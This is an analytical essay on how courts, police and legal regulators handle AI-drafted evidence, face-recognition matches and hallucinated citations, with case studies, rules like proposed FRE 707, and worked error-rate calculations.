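In September 2026, the Court of Appeal in London considered a case with an unusually clear record of what the user of an AI tool had done. Jerome Gibson had pleaded guilty to inflicting grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a blade and two offences of damaging property, and was serving a 44-month sentence. A police officer had used Microsoft Copilot to write the victim's personal statement, which tells the sentencing judge how a crime has affected the victim.

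*AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) quotes the officer's instructions to Copilot. The officer uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", one that would put the offence in the higher harm category for sentencing. The officer then quoted the sentencing guideline and said the aim was the highest sentence and a text "to make a judge or reader weep".

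The court called this "deplorable" and said that no officer "should ever prepare a witness statement of any kind in this way". Gibson still lost this part of his appeal. The sentencing judge had apparently recognised the statement as rhetoric and relied on only two facts in it, that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. The victim had said both in the interview, so the court could be satisfied that Copilot hadn't invented them.

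The officer's instructions explained how the statement came about, and they were indefensible. Copilot had done what the officer asked, so nobody needed to know how it works or how often it makes things up. Training in the tool's errors would not have helped, because better knowledge of Copilot won't correct someone who sets out to get the highest sentence. A lesson on what a victim's statement is for might have helped.

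The ruling doesn't clearly forbid all use of AI in statements. The barristers Dolan and Hill think the court objected to the corruption of evidence, with AI as the means. They point out that English police officers can properly write statements for witnesses, as long as the content is the witness's own uninfluenced evidence and the witness reads it, or hears it read, before signing. Lawyers were turning witness statements into advocacy long before chatbots, and a High Court judge criticised the habit in 2013. On this reading, an officer who used AI only to tidy the victim's own words would be in a different position. The court's phrase "in this way" allows this reading, but an officer would be unwise to rely on it.

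### The arrest report in Arizona

In the early hours of 29 October 2026, an Arizona state trooper arrested Anthony Quidera, who had allegedly been driving at 100 mph on a Phoenix motorway. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), the trooper reported a smell of alcohol, several open containers in the car, and all six signs of intoxication in the roadside tests. The report ended with a notice that Truleo, an AI drafting tool, had helped generate it and that the "content reflects the officer's own observations and recollections."

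Judge Daniel Fenzel, who presided over Quidera's first hearing, released him. Fenzel said the court was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written all or part of the factual allegations, and so could not find probable cause. The order mentioned the trooper's signature and the observations, according to Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*. The prosecution could still go ahead, although Henderson adds that Quidera missed his next court date.

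At a first hearing, the court often has only the paperwork and no trooper to question, so the ruling is less strict than it may seem. A trooper's oath that a statement is true should make it less important who chose the words, and the notice did state that the facts were the trooper's own. But Fenzel couldn't tell from the notice which sentences came from the trooper and which from Truleo. The allegations were also of a kind that appear in many drink-driving reports. A model trained on such reports could easily add a smell of alcohol that nobody mentioned, and the result would look normal.

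The court lacked the user's explanation, but that doesn't mean the trooper lacked training. The department says troopers must complete approved training before using the tool. They must then compare each draft with the camera footage, verify times, names, locations and actions, and correct any errors, and a supervisor must review the report. The trooper may have done all of this. Fenzel had no way to tell, and another day of training for the trooper would not have changed that. He might have been able to tell if the trooper's original input and Truleo's first draft had been attached to the report.

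This was one decision at a preliminary stage, and other courts may well disagree with it. If many follow it, though, officers will have a bad incentive to leave out the notice, because a trooper who used the same tool without one might have had no trouble.

### A face match in the wrong state

On 14 July 2025, police arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota. A face-recognition program had picked her out from billions of photographs collected from the internet, as Vagle recounts in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*. She spent more than five months in jail, first in Tennessee and then in Fargo, until a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December. Lipps had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and she had never been to North Dakota before her arrest.

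The maker had already stated the tool's main limit, that "independent corroboration by trained law enforcement professionals is required". A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the program searches a billion faces and wrongly matches an innocent person once in ten million comparisons (an invented rate). It will find about 100 innocent lookalikes:

$$1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} = 100$$

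If the culprit is also in the database, there are 101 matches, and each has about a 1% chance of being the culprit. In practice, the program ranks the matches and police look at the top few, which improves the odds by an amount that depends on the photograph. Suppose one lookalike in 1,000 was near the crime that day. On average, 0.1 of the 100 innocent people would have been nearby, so someone who matched and was nearby would be the culprit about 91% of the time (1 out of 1.1).

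The second check has to be independent of the first. If a detective compares the suspect's photograph with the image from the bank, a strong resemblance is very weak corroboration, because the program selected the suspect for looking similar. Phone records, bank records or a call to an employer would be much better checks.

Vagle writes that it isn't clear how much corroboration took place between the match and the warrant. West Fargo police admitted "a few errors", including their reliance on a partner agency's use of AI. They could not give the explanation expected of the tool's user, at least in public, possibly in part because one agency ran the search and another acted on it.

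Vagle believes accountability also requires knowing how a tool works internally, and police don't know how the program arrived at Lipps. Requiring that knowledge is fair if the aim is to stop the program making similar mistakes, but it would have done little for Lipps, since even an officer who understood the algorithm perfectly would still have had to find out where she was. A tester's figure for how often the top match is wrong would have been more useful, because the police could have seen from it how little evidence they had.

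Of all these cases, training would have had the best chance of helping in this one. Officers can learn in a few minutes that a face match is a lead and not an identification, and checking a lead is ordinary police work. But the simulator students who had only been told that their aid might fail showed that a warning alone may not be enough. Requiring officers to list the evidence independent of the face match when they apply for a warrant would probably be more effective. In Lipps's case, that list might have been empty. The police chief has since changed the department's AI policies.

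### Why police in England and Wales had to pause

In early June 2026, Alex Murray, head of the national centre PoliceAI, told forces in England and Wales to pause some uses of AI in criminal justice work, including in court statements. Several forces had started using commercial tools before anyone had fully assessed them, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. IBTimes UK describes the instruction as an order to halt, while Police Professional describes it as a pause in some uses until forces have had their systems properly assessed.

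By the end of August, official training included the restriction. The College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) announces a Copilot course, developed with PoliceAI, with the slogan "Use. Check. Own." Officers may use Copilot for administrative tasks but must not use it to create, review or edit anything that forms part of the evidence, unless the relevant governance process has specifically approved that use.

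In this case, the missing explanation had to come from the tester, because an officer can check each statement in a draft but can't find out during a shift how often a commercial product gets statements wrong. Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evaluation*, list possible police uses of language models, including translating interviews, generating witness statements, sorting intelligence and summarising evidence for charging decisions. The tester can't rely on one measurement for all of these, because a low error rate in translation would be almost no evidence that summaries are accurate.

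The course takes about ten minutes, compared with 24 classroom hours for the original radar course. Ten minutes is enough to teach a prohibition, and most officers who remember it will avoid the worst mistakes, but they won't learn to spot a changed preposition in that time. This will matter more once a force gets approval for evidential use, which may happen soon. Police Professional reports that PoliceAI is developing its own tools to prepare and check case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027.

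A pause on untested tools also doesn't deal with misuse. A Derbyshire detective is under criminal investigation for allegedly telling a chatbot to produce case paperwork that would influence charging decisions. Several rape convictions are under review, though no charges had followed by late August. In October, the police watchdog was investigating a senior detective in the same force for allegedly using Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

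### What Rule 707 would demand

American federal courts have a rule for testing expert opinions but none written specifically for machine output. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the court, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. A party might avoid this test by offering a machine's output without an expert. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* explains that proposed Rule 707 would close this loophole by applying the same test to machine output that would be subject to Rule 702 if it came from a person.

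The drafters give the example of an AI diagnostic report, offered in a malpractice case, that concludes a doctor missed a diagnosis. According to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the rule would exempt the output of basic scientific instruments. It isn't obvious whether a modern breathalyser would be exempt.

The rule is not in force. The advisory committee responsible for it approved a draft for public comment in May 2025 but decided a year later not to advance it. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on the draft for the fall of 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

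The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Other critics feared that it would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without a human expert. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. If she is right, that also weakens the Bar Association's argument, because the rules on expert testimony apply only when a party calls an expert. The best remaining argument for delay is that nobody has shown how often parties offer AI evidence without one.

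An older evidence rule, 901(b)(9), lets a party authenticate evidence by showing that a process or system produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this confuses whether the evidence is what the party says it is with whether it is reliable. For example, a printout can come from the machine the party says it came from and still be wrong.

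Rule 707 would require something like the maker's and the tester's explanations, but not the user's. It also wouldn't have changed any of the cases above, even the American ones. Arizona's state courts have their own rules, and a report that a trooper signs is the trooper's account, not a machine's expert opinion. Lipps never had a trial at which the face match could have come up. Rules of evidence mainly govern trials, and someone may spend five months in jail before one begins.

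### State laws on AI drafts

Two states have passed laws specifically about AI in police reports. Utah's 2025 law requires a notice in the report that AI helped write it, and the author must certify that they have checked it for accuracy. Under California's Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, the report must name the AI program, and the officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The police agency must also keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the program and which footage it drew on.

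The duty to keep the first draft is the more valuable of California's additions. A notice like Arizona's gives the reader a reason to be suspicious but no way to resolve the suspicion. With the first draft, a lawyer can see which words the officer changed. If the draft and the signed report are identical, the lawyer has a reason to ask what the officer checked, though this doesn't prove carelessness, since the draft may have been good.

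These laws work only if the agency knows that an officer used AI. *As police increasingly embrace AI, some wait for regulations* (News From The States, 2026) describes officers in several New Jersey towns who now rely on AI to draft incident reports. An agency that buys such a tool can set it to save drafts, but it can't do so for a free chatbot on an officer's own phone. Handlogten (2026), in *Are your employees using AI tools you haven’t approved?*, searched for guidance on this problem and found no rule above the agency level. The FBI's security policy for criminal justice data, revised in June 2026, mentions artificial intelligence once, in a passage on detecting malware. Handlogten's search for one newsletter could have missed something, but an agency evidently can't count on finding an existing rule.

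### The records to keep

Police Professional lists questions that a defence lawyer may ask. Did the officer use AI? What information did it receive, and what did it produce? Did someone check every claim against the original evidence, and did anyone add, remove or alter anything? Is there a complete record? An officer can answer these a year later only with records from the time:

| Record | What it lets someone check | Who or what makes it |
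|---|---|---|
| Tool, version and settings | Whether a published error rate applies | Software |
| Input, including the exact instructions | Whether the tool had the right material, and what the user asked for | Software |
| Raw output, before any edits | Which statements came from the AI | Software |
| Edits, with times | What the user changed, and when | Software |
| Independent evidence | Whether the conclusion stands without the AI | User |
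| Reasons for accepting or changing key statements | What the user relied on, and whether it supports the statement | User |

Software can make the first four records without taking the officer's time, but the last two do take time. An officer who wrote a reason for all 40 statements in a report would soon go back to typing reports by hand, so it seems reasonable to limit those two records to statements that could change the outcome, such as those about who held the weapon, what the suspect said, or why the officer had grounds for a search.

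The accuracy of the other statements still matters. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a memo from prosecutors in King County, Washington, about an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene. Even if the name made no difference to the case, an officer who testifies that such a report is accurate has said something false under oath, and defence lawyers can raise it for years afterwards. A quick check of names, times and places against the dispatch log would catch this kind of error.

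Full records can help a prosecution, though some agencies may prefer not to keep drafts because the defence could use every corrected error. In *R v FGD* (2026), the complainant in a rape trial had prepared for court with an AI tool, and the trial judge stopped the case because of it. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial. *UK trial halts over witness’ AI use* (So, 2026) reports that, according to the lead judgment, conventional coaching usually happens in private with no complete record, so the court can't know what the coach suggested. In this case, everything the AI had suggested was on the complainant's phone, and the jury could see all of it.

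### A weak answer and a strong one

Suppose an officer's signed report says that a man moved his hand toward his waistband. AI wrote the first draft. At the trial, the man's lawyer asks how much of the report came from a computer and how the officer knows that the sentence about the hand is right. (The case and both answers are invented.) A weak answer would be:

> "The program is very reliable. I've used it for a year and never had a problem. I read the draft through before I signed it, and it matched what I remembered. I also asked the program about that sentence, and it said the sentence came from the recording."

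The officer's confident answers don't help much. A tester would have to say how reliable the program is, and a clean record over one year proves little. The officer's memory may have come partly from the draft. The program's comment about its own sentence is more generated text. The lawyer can easily follow up by asking what the video shows at that moment.

A strong answer to the same question might be:

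> "The program wrote a first draft from my camera's audio, and you have that draft. Before I opened it, I wrote a note in the car that his hand went toward his waistband. The draft said 'into'. I watched that part of the video twice, at two minutes fourteen, and his hand stops at his belt, so I changed it. I checked the parts about his hands and what he said to me against the video, but not the rest. I don't know how the program works or how often it gets a word wrong."

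The lawyer can check almost everything in this answer against the note, the draft, the log of edits or the video. The officer also admits to two gaps, which the lawyer will probably use by asking what else the draft got wrong and why the officer left the rest unchecked. The prosecution may need another witness to testify about error rates. But the sentence about the hand no longer depends on the program.

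The second officer needed to have made a note before opening the draft, watched twenty seconds of video, and known that both would matter. They didn't need to know more about AI than the first officer did.

### Is a good account just a rationalisation?

A person who accepted a draft without much thought can still explain the decision well and sincerely believe the explanation. The simulator students who misreported readings they had just looked at were probably not lying, and an officer who "remembers" checking the video might be just as sincere.

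The judges in *FGD* had a similar concern about an AI tool that had turned the complainant's recollections into a clear and consistent narrative and written 24 likely questions with suggested answers. Slaughter and May's *AI as witness coach* quotes the tool's offer to let the complainant see how "strong and consistent" the account was. According to Bristows' *Witness Coaching 2.0* (2026), the court warned that even an honest witness might unconsciously shift the emphasis of their evidence to suit a "better" version of events. This is a judicial view of human nature, not an experimental result, but it fits the finding that an AI-written report can distort people's memory of an incident.

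How much an explanation is worth depends on how often people give an equally good one when they are wrong:

$$\text{odds after the account} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{share of right conclusions that come with such an account}}{\text{share of wrong conclusions that come with one}}$$

Suppose 85% of the statements that officers sign in AI-drafted reports are right. If officers confidently say "I checked it" about 95% of the right statements and 80% of the wrong ones, hearing this raises the probability that a statement is right from 85% to only 87%. If 90% of the right statements and 20% of the wrong ones match a note made before the draft, finding such a note raises the probability from 85% to 96%. These percentages are invented, but researchers could measure real ones by planting errors in drafts, asking officers to justify what they signed, and comparing the justifications for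 right and wrong statements.

The same calculation applies to standard wording. If the notice in the Arizona report goes on every report that troopers write with Truleo, as its wording suggests, it accompanies right and wrong statements equally often. The ratio is then exactly 1, so the notice should not change how likely a reader thinks a statement is to be right. The ratio is also close to 1 for a chatbot's defense of a sentence if the chatbot will defend any sentence it has written.

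Records made at the time are less prone to rationalisation, but they aren't immune to it. An officer who writes down a reason after reading the draft may already be influenced by it, and one who has to give reasons for every report will eventually start pasting in the same one. An account made before the AI was involved helps most. In *FGD*, the complainant had recorded their main evidence soon after going to the police, before using the AI tool, so even the trial judge who stopped the case described it as uncontaminated. An officer's note from the car is a briefer account of the same kind.

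Sometimes it doesn't matter whether an explanation is a rationalisation. If the video clearly shows the hand stopping at the belt, the word "toward" is right, whatever the officer was thinking when signing the report. The officer's honesty about the process matters for statements the video can't settle, such as a smell of alcohol or something a suspect said while the microphone was off. For those, the court has to decide how careful the officer was, and a polished answer given a year later is poor evidence of that.

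## Do the rules that require users to know a tool's limits give them the means?

The officer who gave the strong answer admitted not knowing how often the drafting program gets a word wrong. A judge in New York may now expect lawyers to know something similar about the tools they use to write court papers. Professional bodies and legislators have started to require users to understand their AI tools. Users can check for some kinds of error in a few minutes, but to check for others they would need figures that nobody has published.

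### What the rules require

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, is the main national guidance on AI for American lawyers. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations", and how much of its output they check should depend on the tool and the task. According to Williams, the opinion allows less checking when earlier testing of a tool gives a lawyer a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Lawyers without good evidence about a tool therefore have to spend more time checking its output.

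New York's Part 161, in force since 1 June 2026, lets lawyers and parties use AI to prepare court papers without telling the court (New York State Unified Court System, *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts*, 2026). It also offers judges a model rule they may adopt, under which anyone who uses an AI tool "is expected to understand that tool's capabilities and limitations". They must also review the paper and make sure it contains no invented cases, statutes or other material. By signing, they certify that they have done this, and the court can sanction them if they haven't.

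The duty to review is much easier to meet than the duty to understand. A lawyer can look up a case to check that it exists. The model rule mentions only one specific limitation, that AI tools can invent information and citations, and it gives no way to tell whether someone understands a tool well enough. The certificate about AI also covers only invented content, so it would still be true if a lawyer left out a controlling decision, though that omission may breach other duties.

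Medical bodies take a similar approach. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised that doctors who use AI remain responsible for the result and should be able to explain why they followed the AI's recommendation.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* weakened the general duty on AI literacy in the European Union's AI Act. Article 4 used to require organisations that make or use AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, says the amended article expects no specific level. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, describes the change as one from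 a duty of result to a duty of effort. An employer can now largely comply by running a course, even if the staff learn little from it.

The Act is stricter about systems it classes as high-risk, which include some used in policing, courts and medicine. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias. The maker must also state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which measures of accuracy were used. This is the only rule described here that requires anyone to give users a figure.

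The EU has delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the human oversight duties for stand-alone systems are otherwise unchanged. The stated reason was that technical standards and the bodies that certify systems weren't ready. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only given itself more time.

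Even then, the figure may not help much, because the maker supplies it and one overall accuracy rate can hide poor performance on a particular task. A law firm's research tool will probably fall outside the high-risk rules, because the category for the justice system mainly covers tools that courts use.

### What New York's documents ask for

Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, examined the state's whole official record on AI in legal work. It includes court rules, ethics opinions, bar association reports, the court system's policy for its own staff, and training materials. National documents are in the study only if New York's own documents incorporate them. Williams then matched the duties that recur in this record with concepts from research on automation:

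| Duty | Matching concept | What the lawyer would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the tool's capabilities and limits | Calibration | How often this tool is wrong on this task |
| Check in proportion to the tool and task | Functional specificity | Which tasks the tool does worst |
| Review the output before filing it | The decision to rely on it or not | Which errors a reviewer is likely to catch |

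The documents rarely mention trust. Williams thinks this is reasonable, since law regulates what people do and not their attitudes.

Several of the documents call for figures. A training course tells lawyers to ask whether there is "a known error rate" and, if so, whether it is "considered acceptable". A report on access to justice advises legal aid organisations to set their own measures of success, including error rates. But the state bar association acknowledges that independent studies and benchmarks aren't available. Williams argues that lawyers need to know how often a tool fails, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them. The published error rates for legal tools cover only how often particular products failed at one time.

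Williams accuses legal institutions of substituting procedure for this evidence. They require training, checklists, written policies and human review, all of which are easy to audit. They also tell lawyers to consult specialists, who have no better evidence. The court system approves AI tools for its staff, but approval means only that a tool is technologically safe to use, not that it suits a particular task. A clerk who sees a tool on an approved list could easily think it had been approved for the task at hand.

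Learning a tool's limits is hardest for the least experienced users, and New York's model rule applies to people who represent themselves as well as to lawyers. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analysed 153 Reddit accounts by people who had used AI for legal problems, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority of the accounts described checking the advice, for example by asking a second AI model, though other people may have checked without saying so. Even so, people with urgent legal problems, such as an eviction notice, are unlikely to measure a chatbot's error rate before they use it.

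Williams's evidence comes from one state, and the conclusion that no evidence supports the duties is slightly too strong. The New York courts tell their staff not to use general-purpose AI for legal research or writing because it may invent citations. Staff can follow that advice without knowing the error rate. Evidence also supports some training, since the simulator students who practised on failures caught more of them. But a course can't teach lawyers which tasks a tool does badly if nobody has found out.

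### The firm that had a policy

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees, lawyers on both sides filed briefs citing cases that didn't exist. The *Sanctions Order* issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, dated 8 June 2026, describes how this happened.

The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a Texas firm that had bought an AI research tool about three months earlier. The firm's written policy required its lawyers to verify the tool's output independently, and most of the professional courses she took in 2025 had covered AI. She had told the court that the tool was built for the places where her firm usually worked, which didn't include Mississippi, though she later said that it covered the region. She used it anyway without checking any of its output, and the city's filings contained four invented citations.

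Withers's lead lawyer worked alone and had no AI policy. She had used a drafting program for about six months, and one of her briefs cited two cases that didn't exist. She said she hadn't known that AI could invent cases, but the judge didn't believe her. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in the early sanctions cases often made the same claim.

The court barred both lawyers from appearing before it for two years and fined the city's lawyer $3,500 and Withers's lawyer $2,500. Each side also had a local lawyer whose signature was on the filings but who had not checked the citations. The court disqualified both local lawyers from the case and fined them $1,000 each.

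Williams uses *Withers* to show that a policy can require lawyers to verify a tool's output without specifying how much checking the tool needs. That is a fair criticism of many policies, but *Withers* is a poor example because the judge found the invented cases by trying to look them up, and the city's lawyer could have done the same without knowing the tool's error rate. Williams also cites the case as an example of training used as discipline. The court ordered only Withers's lawyer to take a course, because the other AI user had already taken one.

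The case is better evidence that people skip checks they know how to do. Being caught did not stop Withers's lawyer, who filed papers with invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy case two months after apologising at the hearing. The local lawyers' signatures also show a limit of certification, because a signature makes someone responsible for a document but is weak evidence that they have read it.

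The city's lawyer pointed out that her statements of the law were correct even though the cases were fake. The judge gave her no credit, calling this, in another court's words, a "stroke of pure luck". That seems right, because a reviewer who checks nothing will still be correct whenever the tool is correct.

### How much checking is worthwhile?

A lawyer who follows the rules strictly may find that the tool saves no time. Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that any efficiency lawyers gain from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so its net value to them is often negligible.

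Suppose a lawyer can write a brief in ten hours. AI cuts the drafting to one hour, but the draft contains 40 statements that need checking. If each check takes 12 minutes, checking takes eight hours and the lawyer saves one hour overall. If each check takes 15 minutes, checking takes ten hours and the lawyer loses an hour.

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique from a legal practitioner's point of view, replies that lawyers have always checked other people's work and that editing a decent draft is quicker than writing one. It also points out that Yuvaraj has no data on how long the checks take. A lawyer commenting on the critique answered that someone could waste a lot of time searching for a case that doesn't exist. That is true, but a lawyer can leave out a case without proving it is fictitious, and the extra time comes from having to find a real one to replace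 it. Neither side offers timings, so it is unclear how often AI saves lawyers time after checking.

The lawyer could also check only some of the statements. A check is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent is greater than its cost:

$$p \times d \times L > c \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{d \times L}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the statement is wrong, $d$ is the chance that the check reveals the error, $L$ is the loss from leaving the error in, and $c$ is the working time the check takes. The figures below are invented and express $L$ in working time too, including the harm from sanctions and lost clients.

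| What the lawyer checks | Time per check | Chance of catching an error | Cost of a missed error | Worth checking if the tool errs more often than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a cited case exists | 2 minutes | 100% | 100 hours | 1 in 3,000 |
| Whether the case supports the point | 20 minutes | 80% | 50 hours | 1 in 120 |
| A minor background date | 5 minutes | 100% | 1 hour | 1 in 12 |

The lawyer doesn't need a published error rate for the first row. Nobody has shown that a general-purpose chatbot invents fewer than one citation in 3,000, so it makes sense to look up every case. The second row is harder to decide without a published rate. If the tool misdescribes one case in 50, the lawyer should read them all, but if it misdescribes one in 500, reading them all costs more than it saves. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found that software can't yet do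 this reading reliably.

A lawyer can't decide how much to check based on cost alone, since the duty not to mislead a court applies even when checking is expensive. Williams thinks the rules permit partial checking, but the lawyer has to accept the remaining risk and may be liable if something goes wrong.

The missing error rates therefore matter most when checking is slow and an error would be serious but not disastrous. Much of a lawyer's work meets both conditions, and Yuvaraj's argument is strongest there.

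### What a clean partial check proves

A lawyer who checks a few statements and finds nothing wrong may feel reassured about the rest. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how reassured they should be. Suppose half of all 40-statement drafts contain no false statements and the other half contain two. The lawyer picks five statements at random, and all five are correct. A bad draft would pass this test 76% of the time:

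$$\frac{35 \times 34}{40 \times 39} \approx 0.76 \qquad P(\text{good draft} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.76} \approx 57\%$$

The five checks have raised the chance that the draft is good from 50% to only 57%. The lawyer would need to check 20 statements to reach 80%, and 27 to reach 90%.

How sure the lawyer needs to be depends on the stakes. In Bańka and Chudziak's model, accepting a good document has a value $V$ and accepting a bad one causes a loss $L$. Accepting is worthwhile if the chance that the document is good is at least $L/(V+L)$. If the loss is nine times the value, the lawyer needs to be at least 90% sure.

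Longer documents need more checks. If each bad document has two errors, reaching 80% takes five checks for a document with ten statements and 40 for one with 80. This is a problem with AI drafts because a tool can easily add a page of correct statements, which makes the same two errors harder to find. Bańka and Chudziak confirmed the pattern on sets of claims that other people had labelled true or false. They assumed that a checker never misses an error in a checked statement, so real reviewers would do worse.

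A lawyer who knows where the tool fails can check far fewer statements. If the two false statements are always among the draft's ten citations, the lawyer will find both by checking those ten. Opinion 512 is therefore right that checking should be in proportion to the task, but to apply this, the lawyer has to know which parts of a draft are likely to be wrong.

### Are the rules still useful without error rates?

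One defence of the rules is that they settle who is responsible, which doesn't require any measurements. According to Mondaq's *The more things change the more they stay the same*, New York's advisory committee says its rule creates no new duty. Lawyers already had to make sure their filings were accurate, and the committee is applying that duty to AI. Lawyers also supervise junior colleagues whose error rates nobody has published.

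This is a good argument for holding the signer responsible, which also gives people a reason to check. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers keep checking AI output because they face sanctions if they don't. But Withers's lawyer did it again while waiting for the court to decide her punishment, and one database of AI hallucinations in court cases has more than 2,293 entries. We can't tell from that count whether sanctions work, because we don't know how many lawyers used AI and checked its output properly.

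The comparison with junior colleagues is less convincing. A supervising lawyer learns over time what a particular junior gets wrong, and can ask why they cited a case. A chatbot's explanation may be just more generated text, and the kinds of errors it makes can change suddenly. Holding someone responsible for an error that a review is likely to miss also doesn't help them find it.

Another defence is that AI changes too quickly for error rates to stay useful. The New York City Bar Association keeps its guidance general for this reason. The engineers who tested radar in 1980 could expect officers to be using the same units a year later, whereas a chatbot may have changed before anyone publishes a test of it. But much of the work of testing is writing the questions and agreeing on the answers, which testers can reuse. Williams cites a proposal for a legal benchmark that its maintainers would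 run every quarter. They would have to update the answers as the law changed, but that is less work than starting again.

Lawyers can also run their own trials. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders from New Jersey's public defender office put 100 questions to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. They found problems with 66% of the answers. Some answers were incomplete, too long or unrelated to the question, so this isn't a rate of false statements. Allowing for chance, the true rate of problems on similar questions is probably between 56% and 75%, which is clear enough for deciding whether to rely on the tool.

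Small trials are much better at ruling out a bad tool than at showing that a good one needs less checking. By the rule of three, even 100 clean answers would have been consistent with a problem rate of up to 3%, or about one in 33. In the earlier table, a lawyer could stop reading every cited case only if the tool misdescribed fewer than one in 120. Showing that would take about 360 clean results. Williams complains that offices usually don't record or share their trials. The New Jersey office did publish its result, and if other offices tested the same questions and published theirs, they could combine the results.

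### Who should measure the errors?

A tool's maker can test it most cheaply but has a reason to choose easy questions. Users know what their work is like, but few have the time or expertise to test the tool themselves. Williams wants computer scientists and lawyers to build shared tests together, as they did for document review software, and to build programs that let an office test a tool on its own confidential files.

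Medicine has published more of this kind of evidence than law or policing, though the evidence is far from complete. The audits of AI scribes count errors by type, and the mammography and X-ray experiments come close to measuring how likely someone is to catch an error, in Williams's sense. These studies have weaknesses, but a hospital can see what they measured and challenge their methods.

PoliceAI could do this work for police forces in England and Wales. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) formally launched the centre on 10 June 2026. According to the NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026), PoliceAI has about 50 staff and £75 million over three years to "identify, test and roll out" tools for all 43 forces, including the tool for preparing and checking case files. The NPCC promises "rigorous testing" and a public register of how forces use AI,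 first due in autumn 2026. The announcement doesn't say how many errors a tool can make before PoliceAI will refuse to roll it out.

The trade magazine Convenience Store reports a further promise to test PoliceAI's models independently for accuracy and bias, as already happens with live facial recognition. Independence matters because PoliceAI also has to deliver "significant savings", and an organisation that needs a tool to succeed has a reason not to fail it. The Massachusetts laboratory that hid its failed calibrations is a reason to publish bad results as well as good ones.

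So far, the government has mainly publicised how fast the tools are. Police Professional's *Government says PoliceAI could save 6 million officer hours a year* describes an early trial in which AI reviewed 800 hours of footage from a kidnapping case in three hours, which led to an early guilty plea. The tool evidently found something useful, but the result doesn't show what the tool missed. To estimate that, officers could watch a random sample of the footage it didn't flag, much as lawyers sample the documents their software discards. Pilots in up to ten forces during 2026–27 would be a good opportunity to do this.

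Older police tools have numerical limits, such as the 1 mph error allowed in a radar's tuning-fork test. PoliceAI could set a limit for its case-file tool, for example that fewer than one statement in 1,000 may have its meaning changed. It would need a separate limit for omissions, since a tool can keep every statement it includes accurate by leaving out the difficult ones.

By the rule of three, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 statements and find no changed meanings to show that a tool meets the first limit. They would need more statements if errors cluster in a few files, or if the tool is only slightly better than the limit. At five minutes a statement, the work would take 250 hours, or more than six weeks for one officer. Ten pilot forces could divide it at 25 hours each, and all 43 forces could use the result until the next update.
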